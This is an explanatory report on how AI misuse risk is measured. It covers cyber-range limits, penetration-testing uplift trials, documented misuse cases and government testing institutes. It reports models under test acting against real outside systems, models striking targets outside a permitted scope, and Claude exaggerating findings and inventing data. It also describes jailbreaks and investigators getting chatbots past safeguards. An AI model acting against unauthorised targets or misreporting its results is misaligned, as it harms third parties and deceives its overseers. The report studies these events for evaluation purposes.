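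The token limit also affects estimates of how quickly models are improving. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With 50 million tokens, the estimate for the leading models rises from about two hours to 14, and the trend over the past year becomes about 60% steeper. These estimates are uncertain because the set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

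Testers can also limit the number of turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns per attempt. They rejected a time limit because it would penalise models whose providers responded slowly, and a cost limit because it would penalise expensive models. Both objections are reasonable for comparing models, but attackers have limited time and money, so a claim about attackers also needs results in hours and dollars.

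Results also depend on the tools and prompts used with a model, and a setup that helps one model can hurt another. GPT-5.5 fully exploited none of the 41 flaws with Lee and Brumley's standard tools, but it exploited one with OpenAI's own coding tool, which also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. When the researchers added automatic reminders during the runs, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached the middle level rose from 13 to 22. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same reminders cut that number from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors.

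A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried several sets of tools and gave the model enough computing power for its score to level off. Retries also matter, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and an attacker may need only one success.

### People with and without a model

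Few controlled studies have compared people attacking a network with and without AI. The most informative is about penetration testing, in which people attack an organisation's network with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. In each pair, they randomly assigned one person to use the coding tool Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, and the other to work without any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers checked each reported weakness, and experts gave it between one and eight points for severity. The researchers also ran the model once by itself.

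| Result | People without a model | People with a model | Model alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of verified findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted against targets outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model got the higher score. People with the model were 4.3 times as likely to get into the internal network. If the model made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, ignoring the pairing. The formula used earlier for the laboratory trial suggests about 11 people per group would be enough to detect an effect this large.

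The benefit was uneven, and the highest score, 158, went to someone without a model. Among those who reached the internal network, people with and without the model found weaknesses on about eight machines each, so the model seems to have helped mainly with getting into the network. This comparison is rough, because the three people who got in unaided were probably among the most skilled. The group without a model found 16 weaknesses that nobody with one reported, including ten rated high and one rated critical.

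In a survey that Yu and colleagues ran alongside the study, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used language models for this work in the past year. The control group was therefore working without tools that most of their peers now use. The result measures what AI as a whole adds, and the gain from any single new release would probably be smaller. On the other hand, a stronger model might have helped more. The researchers chose theirs partly because it rarely interrupted authorised work for safety reasons, and they didn't test the strongest models available.

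Other studies provide less evidence about uplift in attacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice with an AI system for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 earlier competitors in a hacking contest. Results from one person can't show how much the system would help anyone else. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that a language model made non-experts better at detecting intrusions, but that is a defensive task. Yu and colleagues' twenty pairs are too few to show whether beginners or experts gain more from a model in attacks, but a trial like the one RAND described could show this.

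Tests of models working alone can replace some of this research. If a model completes an attack by itself, anyone who can get past its safeguards and give it a goal can do at least as much, so no trial with people is needed to show that. But if a model fails alone, people using it might still succeed. In Yu and colleagues' study, the model had one run alone and didn't get into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people using it did. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models can achieve more together than either can separately. That may be right, but even if the model alone had a 65% chance of getting in, the same as the people using it, it would fail a single run about a third of the time.

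Solo tests also can't show how much harm a person could have done without the model. "The Last Ones" includes an estimate of how long an expert would take, which is a useful comparison for a threat model involving experts. For beginners, the relevant figure is how many would ever finish without the model, and measuring that requires a control group.

### The missing defenders

The main objection to results from cyber ranges, which AISI itself raises, is that the simulated networks are too easy to attack. "The Last Ones" includes a path to the database by design. It has no defenders watching for an attack, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so a model that finishes the range might be caught within minutes on a well-run company network.

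Alarms could make a large difference even if each step is unlikely to trigger one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps has a 2% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack. An attacker who makes no other mistakes would then finish 52% of the time. That figure falls to 19% with a 5% chance per step, and to 3% with a 10% chance. Retrying would also be less useful than it is on a range, because defenders who notice one attack can block that route before the next. Nobody can work out the real figures from the existing results, because the range doesn't record whether a step would have raised an alarm.

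One reply is that many real networks are poorly defended too. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. This finding is serious if the concern is criminals who attack small organisations, but it is weak evidence that the model could attack banks or power grids.

Some tests now better address the complaint about a planned path by using real products in which nobody has planted a flaw. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports giving the model 226 such challenges. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one successful attack on a browser component, the test setup had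 switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users have.

OpenAI's experts got further than Irregular did. They gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but barred themselves from suggesting ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, which may explain part of the difference, but the targets also differed. OpenAI has withheld the names of the browser and operating system while their makers fix the flaws. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the experts' published results cover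 only two products.

Attacking hardened software still differs from attacking a network that people are defending. The closest published measure of the latter may be Irregular's set of short challenges on evading detection. Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at these and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra reached 100% in the two other categories, network attacks and exploiting flaws. This suggests that models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. The evidence is thin because the three categories contain only 22 challenges in total.

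AISI has also tried models on a defended system of its own. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for mistakes in the setup of a test copy of its research platform. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can help find weaknesses in a system that professionals maintain. But the staff were working on their own platform and had no need to hide, so the exercise doesn't show whether an outsider could have got in unnoticed.

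In April 2026, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. By late November, it had not announced results from one on its blog. The most informative test would run the same model on the same network with and without the defences, to measure how much they help. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, already varies the security protections around each flaw for this reason. On a defended range, testers could also count the alarms that a model sets off before each milestone, even in failed attempts.

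Greater realism makes tests harder to contain. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber testing, as was common practice, before it discovered that models under test had acted against real people and organisations. A range can include simulated staff, monitoring software and a copy of the internet without connecting to the real one, but building these takes more work than leaving the connection open.

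## Comparing test results with what has happened

Tests show what people and models can do under conditions the testers choose, but only events outside the tests can show whether anyone uses those abilities to cause harm. Governments have faced a similar problem with claims about weapons programmes, and in Iraq investigators eventually settled the main question.

### How investigators checked the claims about Iraq

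In autumn 2002, the US and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and had found no stockpiles when they left in March 2003, just before the US-led invasion. But Iraq could not document the destruction of all its old weapons, so supporters of the war could still argue that it was hiding some.

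The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, then searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by its head, Charles Duelfer. The team no longer needed an Iraqi government's cooperation to visit sites or read documents. Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Duelfer told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Some civilian sites could have been converted to make weapons, but the team found no evidence that any had been (Taipei Times, 2004). Duelfer had expected to find more (PBS, 2004).

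The central claim about Iraq was that it had the weapons, and people with enough access could go and look for them. Most AI misuse claims are predictions that if people get access to a model, some of them will do more harm than they otherwise would. Nobody can check these predictions by inspection, because they concern attacks that people have not yet attempted.

Salon (2004) reported that Tony Blair, the British prime minister, accepted that Iraq had no stockpiles ready to deploy, but said the findings also showed that sanctions were not working. This implies that Iraq would have rearmed without an invasion, a forecast that nobody could check once the invasion had happened. An editorial in The Japan Times (2004) credited UN sanctions with helping to dismantle Iraq's weapons programmes. If that is right, the absence of stockpiles in 2003 was partly due to prevention and does not show that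 the fears of 1991 were baseless.

Some claims about AI concern existing facts, such as whether a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw or whether a particular laboratory is using it for weapons work. Events have begun to show whether these claims, and a few of the forecasts about cyberattacks, are correct.

### AI in real cyberattacks

One forecast, that attackers would hand much of their work to AI agents, has come true. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

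That percentage describes how the group divided the work, not how much the model helped. A state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, perhaps more slowly. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results. Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was (Live Science, *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Some thought AI agents added little to the automated hacking tools that had existed for decades, a view that the test results of 2026 made less plausible.

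In May 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believed was developed with AI's help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This was the first such case Google had found, and the attacker planned to use the exploit widely. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this, but the criminals' own errors probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

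Later cases did more damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, apparently Russian spies, used AI at every stage of its work, including to revise its tools when security products detected them. Several criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used AI to break into companies. In one of their thefts, AI agents did nearly all the work and took login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

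The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours members asked Claude why. As in Active Site's laboratory trial, access to a model did not guarantee success with physical work, although a single failed test is weak evidence that later tests would fail.

| Case | Was someone trying to do harm? | Known result |
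|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Yes | No known mass attack |
| Suspected Russian spies | Yes | Mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records stolen |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Yes | Several large thefts, one of which exposed data from about 200 customers of a software company |
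| Missile developers in Yemen | Yes | One apparently failed rocket test |
| Models under test, 2026 | No | Unauthorised actions against real systems |

The last row covers incidents in 2026 in which models under test by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute acted against real outside systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the systems were real, these incidents are evidence of capability and partly answer the objection that cyber ranges are artificial. They are not evidence of misuse, because no malicious person was involved and the companies had switched off safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its own four cases had goals beyond the tasks it had given them.

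The other rows do show misuse. They establish that serious attackers want these tools and can get real work out of them, but not how much uplift the tools provide. Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement, but the company doesn't compare these attackers with similar groups working without AI, and it acknowledges that criminals were already scanning the internet for weaknesses and extorting victims.

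### Five cases in biology

No publicly documented biological attack has depended on help from an AI model. The closest evidence is in the same Anthropic report, which describes five researchers or groups whose work could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no company had published such evidence before.

| Subject of the research | What Anthropic saw | Effect of the safeguards |
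|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application for work at a military institute that could make the virus more harmful | Blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit related research |
| Avian influenza | Weeks of planning and data analysis on how the virus adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application that Claude drafted in about an hour | Did not block it |
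| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, mainly for new medicines | Blocked little |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins under a state programme, with deliberately vague progress reports | Blocked little |

News coverage was imprecise about the last column. Gounder (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that the company had "blocked five concerning chats", but its safety filters fully blocked only the first request. Anthropic's main response in the other cases was to ban accounts after the researchers had received help. Anthropic says the filters let the venom and toxin work through by design, because they were meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

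Anthropic saw conversations, account details and signs that users were evading its regional restrictions, and had to infer the rest. It inferred that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a proposal because Claude later received material describing results from the project. It judged that the influenza researcher had received limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that a Claude-assisted biological threat is imminent.

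In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in the same article that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea all have biological weapons programmes, so he may have good reasons for his view from elsewhere, but the five cases don't establish that state-sponsored weapons developers were using AI.

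Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, thinks it is impossible to tell from the report whether the work had any connection to a weapons programme. All the pathogens cause disease naturally somewhere, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them, and the US military funds research on infectious diseases too. The hidden accounts could indicate secrecy or scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked not to be named, told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks.

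The disagreement resembles the one over Iraq's civilian sites, which could also have served two purposes. Koblentz would look at each researcher's publications, institution and funding, and at other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An intelligence agency could investigate these, but outsiders can't, because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. It had a fair reason, since identifying innocent scientists could put them in danger.

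The cases also concern a different threat model from most of the biological trials, because the people involved were working scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories. The cases therefore support the worry that state-backed experts want these models, but they neither confirm nor contradict Active Site's result with novices.

### Why the number of reported cases can mislead

Companies see only the misuse they detect on their own services. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. The number of cases it finds also depends on how hard it looks. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

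The number of misuse cases a company reports can rise while misuse falls, if the company gets better at detecting it. Suppose 200 malicious groups use a company's models in one year, and the company catches 10% of them and reports 20 cases. The next year only 150 groups use the models, but the company catches 20% of them and reports 30 cases. Skilled attackers are probably also underrepresented among reported cases, because they are better at making each request look innocent.

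Companies have their own reasons to publish or withhold cases of misuse. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the September report came out while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. A long list of disrupted plots can make a company look vigilant and its models powerful. It can also embarrass the company. These cases might have done so, because several users got a good deal of help before Anthropic banned them. Nobody outside the company can tell how these motives affected which cases it published.

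Even a complete record would have no control group. If criminals use language models as routinely as the penetration testers whom Yu and colleagues surveyed, nearly every attack will soon involve AI, even if the models give criminals no advantage. Learning that an attacker used a chatbot will then be about as informative as learning that the attacker used a search engine.

### The dispute over the Binance theft

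In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement (Mboizi, 2026, *North Korea Denies Role in $6.3 Billion Binance Hack*). Most accounts of the theft mentioned AI, but people disagreed about its role.

*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's own account of a campaign that began in June. An engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The attackers also used fake job interviews, took over employees' devices and compromised one of Binance's internal AI tools. These steps involved AI as a lure and as a target, but they do not show that the attackers used a model themselves.

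*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That is plausible, but a group's general habits don't show how much AI contributed to one theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued that the compromised internal tool was the only new element and that the other steps did not require AI.

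The published evidence better supports Segal's reading. If he is right, the theft is weak evidence about uplift and stronger evidence of the danger of giving a company's own AI tools access to sensitive systems, which none of the uplift trials was designed to test. Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026. The attempt that succeeded would have seemed to confirm a forecast measured in stolen dollars, whether or not the attackers had used AI.

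### When prevention hides the evidence

A warning can lead people to prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If a company adds safeguards because its model might help someone build a weapon, and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, there may never have been a danger, or nobody may have tried. None of the cyber misuse cases Anthropic found were on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than its others. This could mean that the safeguards deterred attackers, that attackers using those models went unnoticed, or that weaker models met their needs.

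When attacks are rare, their absence is weak evidence even without safeguards. Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is 1% a year if AI makes no difference and 3% if the warnings are right. Three years without an attack would be 97% likely if AI makes no difference and 91% likely if the warnings are right, so they would barely favour either view. It would take about 54 years without an attack to favour "no difference" by three to one, which is roughly the strength of the evidence from Active Site's main outcome. A single attack in one year would favour the warnings by the same ratio.

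Now suppose the warnings are right but safeguards bring the risk back down to 1%. A year without an incident is then equally likely whether the model is harmless or is dangerous but well guarded, so no number of such years can show which is true.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying the requests that safeguards blocked. In a secure setting, they could give a sample of those requests to an unrestricted version of the model and ask experts whether the answers would have helped. This would show what the safeguards had withheld, though not whether the user would have acted on it. Open-weight models offer another comparison, because users can run them without a company's filters. However, misuse of these models is harder to observe because users can also avoid the company's monitoring.

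### Incidents that would support or weaken the forecasts

Some forecasts are worded too loosely for later events to contradict them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Risk can rise without leading to an attack, so the absence of one in 2029 would not show that these experts were wrong.

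Cyber forecasts are easier to check because attacks are common. If a country normally has about 100 serious intrusions a year, chance alone would rarely push the number above 130, so a lasting rise to 150, counted the same way throughout, would need another explanation. AI would be a likely cause if the rise came mainly from people with little previous skill, if it followed the release of more capable models, and if investigators who don't work for an AI company recovered records of what the models had done. Faster theft after a break-in would also support the forecasts, and it could be compared with security firms' measurements of intruders' speed from long before attackers had AI agents.

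The forecasts would look weaker if nearly all attackers used AI but succeeded no more often, worked no faster and came from the same skilled groups as before. Better defences could produce the same pattern, because defenders have AI too. In that case, the pattern would still count against a forecast of more harm, but not against the claim that the models help attackers.

In biology, a few well-documented plots would be more informative than years of counting incidents. The strongest support would be a case in which investigators recovered both the conversations with the model and the laboratory work, and could show that the model had got someone past a step where they had been stuck. One such case would prove that a model can provide this help, and several involving people without training would support the forecasts about novices. It would count against those forecasts if plotters had a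 capable model without safeguards, followed its advice for months and still failed at the steps that stopped earlier plotters. For state programmes, the best evidence would be documents, sites and scientists' testimony, like those the Iraq Survey Group collected, showing whether a weapons programme had used AI and what it had gained.

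## Testing by governments and their safety institutes

Companies run most of the tests they use to decide how to release a model, and they also profit from releasing it. Several governments have therefore set up safety institutes to run their own tests. The best known are AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), but most of its published work carries the old name.

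### From agreement to publication

An institute needs an agreement with the developer to test a model before release, because the model is still on the company's computers. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) explains that the agreements cover tests before release and after deployment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also worked with AISI. Either institute can test an open-weight model without its developer's help.

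The company then decides how much the testers can see. They may only be able to send the model questions, as a customer would, or may also be able to examine its internal workings. Deeper access allows a better test, but a leak would do more damage. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, matches kinds of access to closed models with the risks each brings. Institutes usually want to test versions of the model with the company's safeguards off, and according to the technology website Doolpa (2026), companies were expected to give CAISI such versions.

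Testers also have to control what a model can access. After models it was testing acted against real people and organisations, AISI accepted that it should not have given them unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It tightened its controls, reported the incident to the UK's cybersecurity and data protection authorities, and suspended further tests involving Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Eastern Eye. The suspension interrupted the government's collection of evidence about one of the strongest models.

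AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described four testing methods in an early account of its work: automated question sets, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers, uplift trials, and tasks for AI agents. Automated tests are the easiest to repeat for every model, and in April 2024 AISI made Inspect, its software for running them, freely available.

Most of this testing has to happen between finishing a model and selling it. In an executive order of June 2026, the US government asked companies for up to 30 days' access before a wider release. The request was for 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is enough for question sets and agent tasks but too short for a laboratory trial with novices. Active Site's sessions alone lasted eight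 weeks, which would have fitted into 90 days, but the analysis would not have.

The institute then reports to the company, which can strengthen its safeguards before or after release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists this as one of the main uses of AISI's findings. Safeguards seem to have improved. AISI's experts test them by looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of dangerous request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. This doesn't show how much AISI contributed, because the companies were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons. The Belfer Center's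 *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks for public evidence of how companies respond to outside tests, but such evidence leaves out changes that companies made privately.

Institutes publish only some of their results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Outsiders can't check the results of a test while the model is unreleased.

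The two institutes have worked together since April 2024, when they agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and expert staff. Later that year they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Each institute separately tested the Claude model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as its safeguards. Both got past the safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, so their agreement mostly shows that known methods still worked. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.

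### What governments add

Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that companies don't, such as which groups are trying to obtain a weapon and where they have got stuck. A tester who knows this can choose tasks that match a real threat model. CAISI's agreements allow it to test models in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Those models fall under the new testing arrangements.

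Governments can also compare models from different companies. Each company chooses its own tests, time limits and rules for scoring refusals for its system cards, so equally capable models may get different scores. An institute can give every model the same test. CAISI and Scale AI have built one called DualChem, with 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran it on about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

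Scale has kept the DualChem questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, is doing something similar with a new testing platform that uses exclusive data (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping questions private solves one of the problems that weakened GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but it also means outsiders have to trust the people who wrote the questions. The DualChem writers aren't entirely independent of the industry, because Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

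Scale's research lead said one aim of DualChem was to find out how much uplift a novice could get, but a benchmark without a control group can't measure that.

A government's most obvious advantage over a company is that it doesn't earn money from selling models, but it may still want its own industry to do well. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by praising American AI firms and rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, so its staff test the same firms they are meant to help.

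### What government tests lack

The main weakness is that both institutes need the companies' consent to test models before release. A company that dislikes the results can offer less access next time, or none. Even a cooperative company may hand over an early version, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, so an institute's results may not apply to the version the public gets. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that companies' promises of access don't guarantee useful results.

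Biology is the area where governments have the most reason for secrecy and readers have the least information. For example, outsiders can't tell from AISI's account of its internal laboratory studies of novices whether the models gave any uplift. An institute could publish the number of participants and the success rate in each group without describing the task, and readers could then calculate a risk ratio and its confidence interval.

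The new US arrangements are even harder to examine. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office still declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Governments have good reasons to hide test questions, but fewer to hide the rules for who tests what, when, and what happens if a model does badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes changes to the order, objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith", and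 the same objection applies to tests whose rules are secret.

Politicians also influence what the institutes do. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's latest name follows a September order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new name doesn't affect test results, but the government also chooses which dangers to measure, as it did when it picked chemistry for the work with Scale, and others may go unmeasured.

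The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and works more independently of the president, reported on its own test in November 2026. Its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks, and the chatbots' safeguards did not stop them (Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). This is good evidence that all four companies' safeguards had gaps, but measuring uplift would also have required a control group.

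Government findings also go out of date as quickly as anyone else's. The UK government stated in a December 2025 summary that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". Within months, models being tested at AISI had acted against real targets.

### The network's joint exercises

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. At a meeting in San Diego a year later, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). The new name dropped "safety", and according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the change came with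 a new focus on the science of testing.

The network has published three joint exercises.

| Date | Led by | What members tested | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | General knowledge, sticking to the facts in a supplied text, and performance in several languages | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Whether models keep to safety rules in ten languages | Two open-weight models |
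| July 2025 | UK, Singapore, Japan | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Open-weight and closed models |

None of the three exercises covered biological weapons, and only the third covered cyberattacks. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the members that took part in the second exercise, and its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists those in the third. The United States, which had helped lead the first, is on neither list.

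In the first exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested the same model and recorded exactly what they did, to see how differences in method affected the scores. They ran the tests on two platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and worked together to fix errors in the code. The network presented its findings as lessons about method and procedure, not as results about the model. The third exercise had the same emphasis. The exercises are therefore better evidence of why governments' results differ than of how much they differ.

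The second exercise came closest to measuring differences. For the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members tested models in languages ranging from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu, using thousands of newly translated prompts about matters such as crime, privacy and getting around safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. Literal translation was one problem, because a request that is obviously criminal in one culture may sound odd or harmless in another.

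Grading can also distort a comparison between countries. Members used both people and a language model to judge the answers, and the two did not agree equally well in every language. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in each of two languages, and the automated grader misses one in ten unsafe answers in the first language and four in ten in the second. The recorded rates are then 9% and 6%, and the model wrongly appears safer in the second language.

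When each country grades answers in its own language, a difference in scores could come from the model, the translation or the graders. Separating these causes would require every team to grade some of the same answers, such as a shared set in English.

When testing agents, the settings can matter more than the language. If two governments had run AISI's range "The Last Ones", one with a limit of 10 million tokens and the other with 100 million, they could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise. Running the same tasks with several teams is a good way to find settings that one team would have taken for granted.

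Two institutes can also get different results when they run the same test in the same way. If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each attempt and each institute makes ten attempts, their totals will differ by three or more about 26% of the time, for example with four successes at one and seven at the other. Members should therefore check whether a gap is larger than chance would usually produce before they look for a cause. With only ten attempts each, few gaps will be that large.

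The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in 2026 and issued its first guide to best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers automated tests, starting with how to define an evaluation's purpose. Following the same guide should make members' results easier to compare, but it may also make them less independent, since members are more likely to share the guide's mistakes.

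### The power to demand a test

The European Union has the strongest legal power to test AI models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law. It can also do so to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

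The Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission's power is therefore clearest after release, when an open-weight model can no longer be recalled.

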